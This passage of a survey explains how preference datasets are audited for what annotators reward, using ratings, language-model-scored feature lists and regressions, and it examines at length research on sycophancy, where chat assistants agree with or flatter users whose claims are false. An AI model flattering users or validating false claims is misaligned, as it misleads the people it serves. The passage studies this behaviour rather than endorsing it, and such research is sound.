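To test whether tone affects error ratings, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses, some with hidden instructions to be cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. A third group of crowdworkers confirmed that the instructions had changed the responses as intended, although more complex responses also seemed more assertive. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each error type to estimate the true error rates.

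Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They found more factual errors when models were instructed to be cautious than when models received no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, but the comparison excludes refusals and the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

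The researchers knew what they were testing and could see how assertive each response was, so their own checks may have some bias. Still, if assertiveness does affect factuality ratings, that would be a serious problem for comparing ratings within pairs. When one response is confident and the other hedged, the gap between their factuality ratings would partly measure tone. An audit that used those ratings to explain why one response was chosen would then attribute some of the effect of a confident tone to factual accuracy.

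Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall quality (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). Annotators may reward a confident tone, or good responses may sound more confident. Unlike the comparison with the researchers' own checks, these correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Ratings compared with direct choices

HelpSteer2's annotators also chose between the two responses after rating them, and these choices were released in 2024. Annotators could call one response slightly better, better or much better, but could not declare a tie. The strength of their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of this correlation may come from annotators wanting to be consistent, because they chose right after rating.

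The ratings still missed many preferences, so equal ratings are poor evidence that annotators saw no difference. Helpfulness scores were equal in about 27% of pairs, and annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those, or about one pair in eight overall.

Annotators' choices also partly reflect the guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes the instructions, which told annotators to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. If annotators complied, a preference for brevity among nearly equal responses may come from the instructions rather than their own taste.

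NVIDIA's later datasets moved away from numerical ratings of attributes. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators wrote feedback on how helpful responses were, and other annotators edited the responses using that feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected one overall comparison for each of about 40,000 pairs, with a reason of one or two sentences. Agreement was 0.89, again after removing outliers and pairs with large disagreements. This format records what annotators chose to mention but no longer scores every attribute in every pair.

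Ratings on the single scale still depend on who gives them. Most annotators on general, science and coding tasks came through one contractor and often rated one response as clearly better. Those on multilingual tasks came through another contractor and more often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the contractors may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike.

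Other researchers still use the older ratings. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's five attributes to define different preference profiles and tests whether models can choose responses that match each one. *ORBIT* (2026) tries to make a model more helpful, coherent and concise at the same time. One of its baselines selects HelpSteer responses that score above 3 for coherence and meet limits on helpfulness and verbosity. The only score above 3 is 4, which 39–49% of the responses receive, so the coherence condition can't distinguish the most coherent responses from the merely good ones.

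## Fixed lists of features scored by a language model

HelpSteer2 needed detailed guidelines and heavy filtering to get people to agree on five attributes. A language model can compare responses on dozens of attributes far more cheaply, even in older datasets whose annotators recorded only a choice. Researchers write a list of attributes, have the model compare the two responses in each pair on each attribute, and check which of its judgments correlate with the human choice.

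### From answers to coefficients

Researchers give a language model, called an LLM annotator, the prompt and both responses, but not the label. They ask it questions such as "Which response is more polite?" and code each answer as +1 for response A, −1 for response B, and 0 for no clear difference.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is correct and takes one line. Response B is warm and chatty, but gives the wrong time. The annotator might code this pair as +1 for truthful, +1 for concise, −1 for friendly and 0 for polite.

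A logistic regression then predicts the human choice from the codes. With φⱼ for the code of feature j and αⱼ for its coefficient, the formula is

P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_Kφ_K)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the annotator's codes instead of the exact differences between the responses. If the coefficients for truthful, concise and friendly are 0.24, 0.05 and 0.10, the sum for the egg pair is 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.19, and A has a 55% chance of being chosen.

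A coefficient of 0.24 means that having more of the feature multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^0.24, or about 1.27, if the other codes stay the same. That raises a 50% chance to 56% and a 70% chance to about 75%. Holding the other codes fixed is the reason to use a regression, since raw counts mix the effects of features that tend to occur together. To separate those effects, the regression needs pairs where the features don't occur together, so its estimates are uncertain if there are few such pairs.

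The codes record only the direction of a difference, so a response that is slightly more polite than the other gets the same +1 as a polite response paired with an abusive one.

### Twenty-three features in HH-RLHF

In the best-known study of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human feedback encourages models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 random pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 had suggested possible features, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings, which left 24 questions, or 23 features if the two questions about agreeing with the user count as one. The other features include whether a response is more truthful, authoritative, empathetic, funny, concise, rigorous or relevant. In each prompt, the researchers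 reminded GPT-4 that the two responses might be about equal.

On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted 71.3% of the choices. The 52-billion-parameter reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on the same data reached about 72%. With 1,000 pairs the standard error is 1.4 points, so the difference is within sampling error.

The accuracy shows that the 23 features together carry about as much information as the reward model's score, but it doesn't establish that the list contains nearly everything the crowdworkers cared about. Several questions, such as which response is better written, more informative or more relevant, come close to asking which response is better. GPT-4 read the full text to answer them, so its answers could reflect qualities that are not on the list. The accuracy is also weaker evidence that each feature measures what its name suggests.

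No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 points. The regression can still be right 71% of the time because several features often favour the same response. For example, if five features with coefficients of 0.24 all favour one response, it has a 77% chance of being chosen.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although being authoritative predicted the choice better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The results are therefore compatible with crowdworkers who usually liked true answers and also liked answers that agreed with the user.

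The high rank of agreement with the user's beliefs depends partly on how Sharma and colleagues reported it. They combined the effects of two features, agreement with beliefs the user had stated and agreement with beliefs the user had implied, because the two estimates were negatively correlated. This happens when features overlap and the data don't determine how to divide an effect between them. Combining the effects is sensible, but "engaging" and "entertaining" also overlap, and the researchers ranked those separately.

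### What the prior does to rare features

Sharma and colleagues used a Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior belief about the coefficients and updates it with the data. Their prior was a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with the same exponential decline on both sides:

p(αⱼ) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|αⱼ| / b), with b = 0.01

They chose b by checking accuracy on held-out pairs. Such a narrow prior pulls every coefficient towards zero, and it pulls harder on rare features. To see how much, consider one positive feature alone, with W wins among the n pairs in which it differs. The data push the coefficient up with a force of W − np, where p is the win rate the model currently assigns. The prior pushes down with a constant force of 1/b = 100. The two balance when

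p = (W − 100) / n

In other words, the prior acts like turning 100 wins into losses, except that it can't push the estimate below 50%.

Suppose the invented dataset from the first section is enlarged to 15,000 pairs. Headings differ in 9,000 pairs and win 4,950 of them, so their estimated win rate falls only from 55% to 54%. Admitted uncertainty differs in just 450 pairs and wins 360, and its estimated win rate falls from 80% to 58%. A feature's most probable coefficient is exactly zero if its wins exceed its losses by fewer than 200 pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset.

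The published estimates are medians from 6,000 simulated draws, and all the features are in the model together, so these figures are approximate. A small coefficient in this study can mean either that people hardly cared about a feature or that it rarely differed between responses. The prior helps predict new choices because it keeps the model from relying on chance patterns, but it is less suitable for finding strong preferences about uncommon attributes.

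### Forty traits in three datasets

Another approach is to skip the regression and report each feature separately. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that does this for 40 traits. The traits cover format (eight, such as bold text or numbered lists), tone (ten), engagement and flattery (ten), safety (six), and reasoning and justification (six). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated the responses, and for each trait it could pick one response, both or neither.

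The toolkit's main measure is called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance, or the trait's coverage, is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one response over the other. Kappa (κ) is agreement with the human choice beyond chance. Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 50%, so κ = 2 × win rate − 1. Strength is relevance times κ, or coverage × (2 × win rate − 1), which equals the win-loss margin.

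The usual Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the first or second response. It fails here because the LLM annotator saw the responses in random order. In MultiPref's files, 77% of the preferred responses are stored second. The usual formula counts this imbalance as a habit shared by the annotators, which shrinks the strength of conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.

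The researchers analysed about 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, 10,000 from MultiPref and 8,000 from PRISM. Each cell in the table gives the coverage, the win rate when the responses differ and the margin in percentage points. The win rates follow from the published kappas.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 96%, 58%, +16 | 96%, 68%, +34 | 94%, 64%, +26 |
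| More concise | 47%, 40%, −9 | 66%, 28%, −29 | 79%, 36%, −23 |
| More structured formatting | 71%, 62%, +17 | 47%, 75%, +23 | 20%, 73%, +9 |
| More bold and italics | 60%, 57%, +8 | 31%, 77%, +17 | 2%, 68%, +1 |
| More factually correct | 30%, 68%, +11 | 14%, 76%, +7 | 26%, 76%, +13 |
| More confident statements | 43%, 62%, +10 | 22%, 65%, +6 | 44%, 61%, +10 |
| More polite | 42%, 51%, +1 | 34%, 71%, +14 | 58%, 63%, +15 |
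| More ethical considerations | 19%, 49%, 0 | 27%, 66%, +8 | 48%, 64%, +13 |
| Refuses to answer | 7%, 13%, −5 | 5%, 59%, +1 | 16%, 34%, −5 |

Structured formatting and verbosity have the largest positive margins in Chatbot Arena, followed by factual correctness. The top traits in MultiPref are verbosity, structured formatting and giving more examples (+22), and in PRISM they are verbosity, formal language (+17) and politeness. Conciseness has the most negative margin in all three datasets. An avoidant tone is next in Chatbot Arena (−7) and PRISM (−6). In MultiPref, no other trait has a margin below −1.

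Verbosity has a larger margin than factual correctness in every dataset only because responses differ in verbosity far more often. Gemini found a difference in factual correctness in at most 30% of pairs. In those pairs, people chose the more correct response more reliably than they chose the more verbose response in pairs that differed in verbosity.

A margin near zero can arise because the response with more of an attribute wins only about half the time, or because the attribute rarely differs between the two responses. In Chatbot Arena, politeness differed in 42% of pairs, and the politer response won about half of them. Bold and italic text has the same margin in PRISM, but it differed in only 2% of pairs, and the response with more of it won about two thirds of those. Reinforcing the user's anger differed in at most 1% of pairs in every dataset, so its margin of zero is almost no evidence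 of what people want.

In Chatbot Arena, one response was more offensive than the other in 70 of the 10,000 pairs, and the more offensive response won about 87% of those. In MultiPref, the more offensive response won about 15% of the time. Arena visitors may have asked for crude jokes, or the less offensive response may have been a refusal. With only 70 Arena pairs, it is better to read them than to base a theory on the percentage.

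The direction also reversed for refusals, which lost heavily in Chatbot Arena but won slightly more often than they lost in MultiPref. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from HH-RLHF, including the part where people tried to provoke harmful answers. Refusing is probably the better response more often for those prompts than for Chatbot Arena's.

On the same MultiPref pairs, the margin for verbosity was 30 to 32 points for experts, 37 for non-experts and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may follow simpler rules than experts. Experts may also have noticed more errors in long answers, which would lower the margin even if they liked length as much as the others did.

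Because there is no regression, each trait's margin includes the effects of other traits that tend to accompany it. Gemini usually assigned factual correctness to the same response as structured formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. The 10-point margin for confident statements in Chatbot Arena could therefore come partly from length or accuracy. Sharma's regression could help separate these traits, but its coefficients would be unstable where the traits overlap.

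### The three most prominent differences

An annotator that must answer every question on a fixed list can't show which differences stand out to a reader. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) instead had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each pair and, where it made sense, say which response was better on each.

They then separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. They took the 11 relevant features, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, from a reward model called ArmoRM. They chose the 21 irrelevant ones, such as writing style, tone and sarcasm, themselves. A difference is "desired" if it is in a relevant feature and favours the chosen response.

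The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and several models generated new responses. The table shows results for 200 pairs from each of three training sets. For the last column, the researchers compared a small Llama model's answers to 200 other prompts before and after training, and counted the relevant differences that favoured the trained model.

| Source of responses and labels | Relevant | Desired | Desired after training |
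|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the Llama model, labelled by ArmoRM | 64.7% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, labelled by ArmoRM | 61.8% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Same Gemma and Mistral responses, Gemma always chosen | 62.5% | 36.3% | 23.3% |

In every set, more than a third of the prominent differences were irrelevant. Among the relevant ones, about 33% to 42% did not favour the chosen response.

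The last two rows use the same responses. ArmoRM preferred Mistral's response in roughly 30% of these pairs, so always choosing Gemma reversed about that many labels. The model trained on the always-Gemma labels improved less on relevant features. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3%, while training on ArmoRM's labels raised it to 20.0%. Gemma's responses also differed from Mistral's in style, for instance by using more emojis, and the trained model picked this up because a rule that always prefers one model's responses also marks their style as preferred.

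The training sets are harder to distinguish, and the gap between 39.9% and 36.3% could easily be chance. Each share is based on 600 differences (three in each of 200 pairs), so its standard error is at least 2 points. The definition of relevance and most of the labels also came from ArmoRM, so a high share of desired differences partly reflects agreement between GPT-4o mini and ArmoRM.

Huang and Goyal used this analysis to support a numerical measure of how useful a pair is for training, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

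DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the difference in reward score, e is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained model gives the two responses. DCRM is high when a small change to the text makes a large difference in reward. Across training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone.

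The limit of three keeps trivial differences from filling an audit's results. But it also makes a pair with ten differences look the same as a pair with three, and a small difference that occurs in every pair may never make the top three. The method also treats tone as irrelevant, even if the user asked for a particular one.

### How well the annotator scores the traits

Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers by hand and judged them good, and Claude 2 gave qualitatively similar results. They argue that occasional errors matter little in such a large dataset. A large dataset reduces random variation, but not the bias that errors introduce. Suppose people choose the more truthful response in 70% of the pairs that differ in truthfulness, and the model mislabels which response is more truthful in a random fifth of those pairs. The measured win rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%,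 and adding more pairs makes this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 70%. A regression can also attribute some of the missing effect to correlated features that the model scores more accurately, such as confidence.

Findeis and colleagues checked this in more detail. Two of them labelled ten traits in 101 Chatbot Arena pairs without seeing the annotator's answers. In 80% of cases, Gemini agreed with their combined labels on whether the two responses differed in a trait. When both found a difference, they agreed on which response had more of the trait in 88% of cases, and in 95% for verbosity.

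Gemini agreed with the researchers on factual correctness only 64% of the time, although the two researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. This matters because factual correctness has the third-largest margin in Chatbot Arena, where voters chose the response that Gemini called more correct about 68% of the time. If Gemini were right in 64% of cases and its errors were unrelated to voters' tastes, even voters who always chose the more correct response would match it only 64% of the time. Gemini may therefore call a response more correct partly because it is better in other ways, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported factual errors in responses that were merely off-topic. The evidence is thin, since probably no more than about 30 of the 101 pairs were involved. Requiring three unanimous votes from Gemini raised the agreement to 78%, and GPT-5 mini reached 96% under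 the same rule.

People also had more difficulty deciding whether a trait differs at all. In 78% of pairs, the two researchers agreed on whether the responses differed in politeness, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement, and kappa was only 0.09. Kappa for confident statements was 0.10. Coverage figures for such traits depend heavily on how readily the annotator declares a tie.

Gemini's own answers show the same problem. It labeled one response more verbose in 96% of Chatbot Arena pairs but labeled one more concise in only 47%. Concise can mean free of padding as well as short, so the two labels need not mirror each other exactly, but in many pairs Gemini labeled one response more verbose and neither more concise. The 94% coverage of verbosity in PRISM also shows that small differences can count, since every model there was told to stay within 50 words.

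Changing the annotator can reverse a result. Findeis and colleagues had both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare ten models' responses with GPT-4o's. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out much more polite than GPT-4o, with a strength of +0.47, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it came out less polite, at −0.22. The two annotators agreed on the direction of 95.5% of the results that were statistically significant for both.

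The researchers tested whether annotators favour models from their own family, using the GPT models as a baseline. On average across traits, Gemini scored the Gemini models only 0.025 higher than Claude did. Shifts for single traits were typically around 0.1, and the largest was 0.54. These shifts could reflect favouritism or different readings of a word such as "casual". They may be smaller in an audit of human choices, because strengths are often much larger in comparisons between models, such as these, than in preference data.

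The procedure affects the results even when the annotator stays the same. VibeCheck is another tool that has a language model compare responses on named traits. On 1,000 MultiPref pairs, with GPT-4o mini as the annotator for both tools, Feedback Forensics gave verbosity a strength of 0.23 and VibeCheck gave it 0.00 on an equivalent scale. For conciseness, Feedback Forensics gave −0.25 and VibeCheck gave 0.01. The tools agreed on the direction of the other eight traits tested, but verbosity and conciseness had the largest strengths in Feedback Forensics.

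Feedback Forensics lets users save money by asking about many traits in one prompt, but this adds another possible source of error. A language model writes its answers in sequence, so after calling response A more confident, it may be more likely to call A more correct. This would resemble the halo effect in human ratings and exaggerate the correlations between traits. Sharma and colleagues put one question in each prompt, which prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, but a general preference for one response could still affect every answer. Scoring the same pairs both ways and changing the order of the questions would show how large the effect is.

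### Who writes the list

A regression can attribute preferences only to the features it includes. Sharma and colleagues included no direct measure of length. They measured conciseness by asking which response used fewer unnecessary words and stayed on topic, so a long response could be rated more concise. Chosen responses in this part of HH-RLHF are longer on average, and any preference for length itself would show up under features like "informative" or "rigorous".

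They tested the ranking by removing one feature at a time and by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time. The broad pattern held in both tests. But removing a feature only shows what happens when the list lacks something similar to the features on it. The test would not reveal an unlisted quality that influenced the crowdworkers and was unlike the listed features.

How a list is compiled can also bias the results. Findeis and colleagues drew theirs from research on model quirks, online discussions and earlier automated searches of preference data. They favoured traits that several sources mentioned, that had performed well in their own experiments and that they thought would be informative. This is reasonable for a practical tool, but the list leans towards traits that someone had already noticed, so it can't fairly estimate what share of all attributes people care about.

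The researchers ran VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that derives principles from the choices, on MultiPref pairs. The searches found three qualities that were not among the 40 traits: level of detail, completeness and technical complexity. Verbosity probably captured some of these indirectly, since complete answers are usually longer.

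## One attribute measured again: agreement with the user

Using regression, Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to favour responses matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, other things being equal. Later papers often cite this result to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chat assistants to flatter users and agree with them too readily. But a response that agrees with a user who is right may just be correct. A regression coefficient also doesn't show how often the users were right, or how often the two responses differed in how much they agreed with the user.

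*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured both in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, or validating something the user said when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

### Grading the claim and the response

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Each Community Alignment example yields three pairs, because one response was chosen over three others.

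Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the main grader, first gave each claim one of seven validity labels:

- Valid claims are accurate and well supported.
- Partially valid claims leave out an important qualification.
- Invalid claims are false.
- Unsupported claims lack good evidence, such as the claim that turmeric cures arthritis.
- Contested claims divide experts, such as the claim that remote work is more productive.
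- Religious or value-based claims rest on faith or moral views.
- Unverifiable claims concern the user's own experience, such as being yelled at by a boss.

It also judged how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much harm a wrong reply could do. It then placed the response on a seven-step agreeability scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation (6). A separate yes-or-no flag marks inappropriate agreement. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, a reply that calls the science complex and still debated gets the flag, even though it never says the user is right.

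Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority view on 275 (92%). In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that most of the researchers considered acceptable. The grader was also right on 93% of another 99 examples, whose labels five experts settled by discussion. Both tests cover the yes-or-no flag, so they don't measure how well the grader places responses on the seven-step scale.

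### How often the responses differ

In the table, the last two columns follow from the three before them.

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen more agreeable | Equal | Chosen less agreeable | Win rate when differing | Win-loss margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | +1.5 |

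Ties are the most common outcome in every dataset. HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because its responses differ in agreeability more often (60% of pairs versus 48%). When the responses differed, annotators favoured the more agreeable one equally often in both datasets.

Community Alignment differs from the other two in both respects. Only 30% of its pairs differ in agreement with the user, so its margin would be only about 5 points even if its annotators had chosen the more agreeable response in 59% of those pairs. Two responses can agree with the user equally even though most candidates were generated with an instruction to be diverse, because responses that express different values can all agree with the user.

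Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that the chosen response in Community Alignment was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. Whether this is evidence against a preference for agreement depends on how often one response was more agreeable than the other three. If that happened in 21% of the sets, annotators choosing at random would produce the same figure.

The 59% for HH-RLHF is close to what Sharma and colleagues found. In their regression, no feature moved a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 points from 50%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the regression controlled for other features and shrank its coefficients, but the newer study doesn't contradict the older one on HH-RLHF.

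### Other graders

The researchers had two more models grade many of the same pairs. Each cell gives the share of pairs that differ, the win rate when they differ, and the margin in points.

| Grader | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 60%, 59%, +10.6 | 48%, 59%, +8.6 | 30%, 52%, +1.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 57%, 56%, +7.1 | 48%, 61%, +10.2 | 45%, 52%, +1.5 |
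| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54%, 59%, +9.2 | 48%, 60%, +9.2 | 28%, 56%, +3.4 |

All the margins are positive, and Community Alignment always has the smallest. The order of the other two datasets depends on the grader. With Claude's grades, Chatbot Arena has a larger margin and a higher win rate than HH-RLHF. Claude found a difference in 45% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 30% for the main grader. Some of the variation between graders may come from which pairs they graded, because the two additional graders covered only some of them.

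The three models agreed much less on individual pairs. For Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs that all three graded, any two models gave the same answer (first response more agreeable, second more agreeable, or equal) only 54–61% of the time. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. If these disagreements reflect random grading errors, the annotators' real preference could be somewhat stronger than 59%.

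### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

An average margin favoring agreement could come from annotators who like agreement whatever the user says, or from annotators who dislike seeing a correct claim challenged. Comparing subsets of the data with different kinds of claims or users helps distinguish the two explanations. The table shows win-loss margins in points.

| Claim | Topic or user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
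|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid | User's own work or plans | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Valid | User resists disagreement | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid | User invites criticism | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Contested | Factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested | Moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unsupported | User's view of themselves | too few | too few | −7.7 |
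| Invalid | Moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid | User invites criticism | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF reasonably well, since its margins are high for valid claims and low for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena fits less well, because its largest margin in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where a preference for agreement would be most worrying. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so some may have voted for answers that took their side in a quarrel.

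The effect of the stakes also varies by dataset. As potential harm goes from low to high, the margin rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stays below 2 in Community Alignment.

Margins from small slices are noisy. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 pairs, and at 100 pairs a margin has a standard error of about 7 points if half the pairs differ. The +23.4 margin would still be clearly above zero at that size, but the −2.3 margin might not be distinguishable from zero. The labels are also coarser than the row names suggest, because a conversation takes the validity label of its worst claim and can count under several topics. An "invalid moral" conversation may therefore combine a false factual claim with a reasonable moral one.

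The main comparison of slices has no row for false factual claims, which would be the most direct test of whether people reward agreement over accuracy. A separate breakdown for Community Alignment's American annotators does include them, and it also reports ties:

| American annotators | Pairs | Equal | Win rate when differing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | 852 | 80.4% | 59% | +3.4 |
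| Invalid factual claims | 375 | 51.5% | 60% | +10.1 |
| Contested claims about oneself | 267 | 45.3% | 37% | −14.2 |

The win rates are almost the same whether the user was right or wrong, but the margin is three times as large when the user was wrong. Responses to a true claim usually all accept it, while responses to a false one more often include both acceptances and corrections, so the same preference produces a larger margin. The 60% is uncertain because the 375 pairs come from only 125 choices. In the third row, by contrast, annotators usually chose the less agreeable response to a debatable claim about the user.

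### Inappropriate agreement and inappropriate challenges

The yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement gives smaller margins than the agreeability scale. In HH-RLHF, 8.8% of pairs had the flag only on the chosen response and 6.4% only on the rejected one. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. When exactly one response was flagged, it was chosen about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

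Annotators objected more consistently to the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right. When only one response in a pair did this, it won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 40% of the time in the other two datasets. So part of the average preference for agreeable responses is a dislike of unwarranted correction, which a developer would probably want a model to learn.

Inappropriate agreement was also common in both chosen and rejected responses. The main grader flagged 42% of responses in a large subset of the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs, and about 17% of pairs in the two datasets have exactly one flagged response. If that 17% also holds in the subset, both responses agreed inappropriately in roughly a third of pairs. The labels on those pairs can't show whether annotators would have preferred a correction. The true share of such pairs is probably lower, since the main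 grader flags more readily than people do and the other two graders flagged only 31–32% of responses.

### Validation in personal advice

Many people ask chat assistants about relationships or work, where there may be no false claim to correct. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of sycophancy to these cases using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. By this definition, a model is sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, for instance by reassuring someone who is behaving badly.

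The researchers found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 in UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4o to check each response for four features. Preferred responses more often contained emotional validation and indirect language, such as hedged suggestions. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in how often they suggested only coping strategies or how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

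The result for framing may reflect a lack of variation. On a separate set of advice questions, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses on average, compared with 60% for human answers. If responses in the preference data accepted it at the same 90% rate and independently of each other, only about 18% of the pairs, or 250, would differ. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a win rate of 55%, which would change the average by less than 2 points. The models also offered emotional validation more often than people did (76% against 22%), so annotators choosing between two model responses may seldom have seen blunt advice like a person might give.

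*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, again concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it found significantly higher rates of sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets, but the differences were small. *ELEPHANT* also cautions that the same validation can comfort one person and mislead another. The results therefore show a modest preference for reassurance, but not how often that reassurance was misplaced.

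### What a reward model could learn from a weak preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the theory that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. But they audited labels without training a model on them, and they acknowledge that a dataset with many valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

Suppose 1,000 pairs differ in agreeability. In 800 of them the user is right, and annotators choose the more agreeable response 480 times (60%). In the other 200 the user is wrong, and they choose it 90 times (45%). Overall, they choose the more agreeable response 570 times, so a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones gives agreement a weight of ln(570/430), or about +0.28. It then rewards agreeing with false claims, although annotators more often preferred corrections in those cases.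 A model that can tell them apart could learn a weight of +0.41 for true claims and −0.20 for false ones. Label counts alone can't show which will happen, because that depends on how well the reward model recognises false claims.

Training can also turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the standard set-up, in which a parameter β controls how strongly training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. If two responses differ in reward by 0.28, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^(0.28β). With β = 5, a model that originally agreed with the user half the time would agree about 80% of the time.

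Results from trained models suggest that this amplification is often small or absent. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training, using three benchmarks that measure whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. After preference training, Tülu 3 adopted users' opinions more often (92%, up from 85%) but gave up correct answers less often (45%, down from 51%).

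These models may have been trained on preference data very different from the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited, so we can't infer from their results how training on those datasets would affect sycophancy. The results do show that models can be highly sycophantic before any preference training, since Yang and colleagues found most of the final level already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. This could also explain some of the ties in preference data. If the models that write the candidate responses already tend to agree with users, both responses in a pair will often do so.

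## Principles extracted from the choices

Counts, ratings and fixed lists require someone to choose the attributes in advance. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead infer them from the preference labels. They show a language model which response an annotator chose, ask it to guess why, and keep the guesses that also predict choices in other pairs.

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) takes existing judgments of responses and looks for a constitution, a short list of principles in plain language, that would reproduce them. It reverses Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which people write the constitution and a language model judges responses by it to produce training data.

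### The objective

Findeis and colleagues treat this as a compression problem. They look for the constitution c that gives

max agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original labels, p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M produces when it follows the constitution c, and |c| for the number of principles. Agreement, also called reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The limit n, usually five, forces the constitution to generalise. Without it, a constitution could reproduce the labels with a separate principle for every pair, without explaining them.

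Because the formula includes the model M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another. A principle also counts as good if it helps M match the labels, whether or not any annotator thought of it.

### One principle, from guess to constitution

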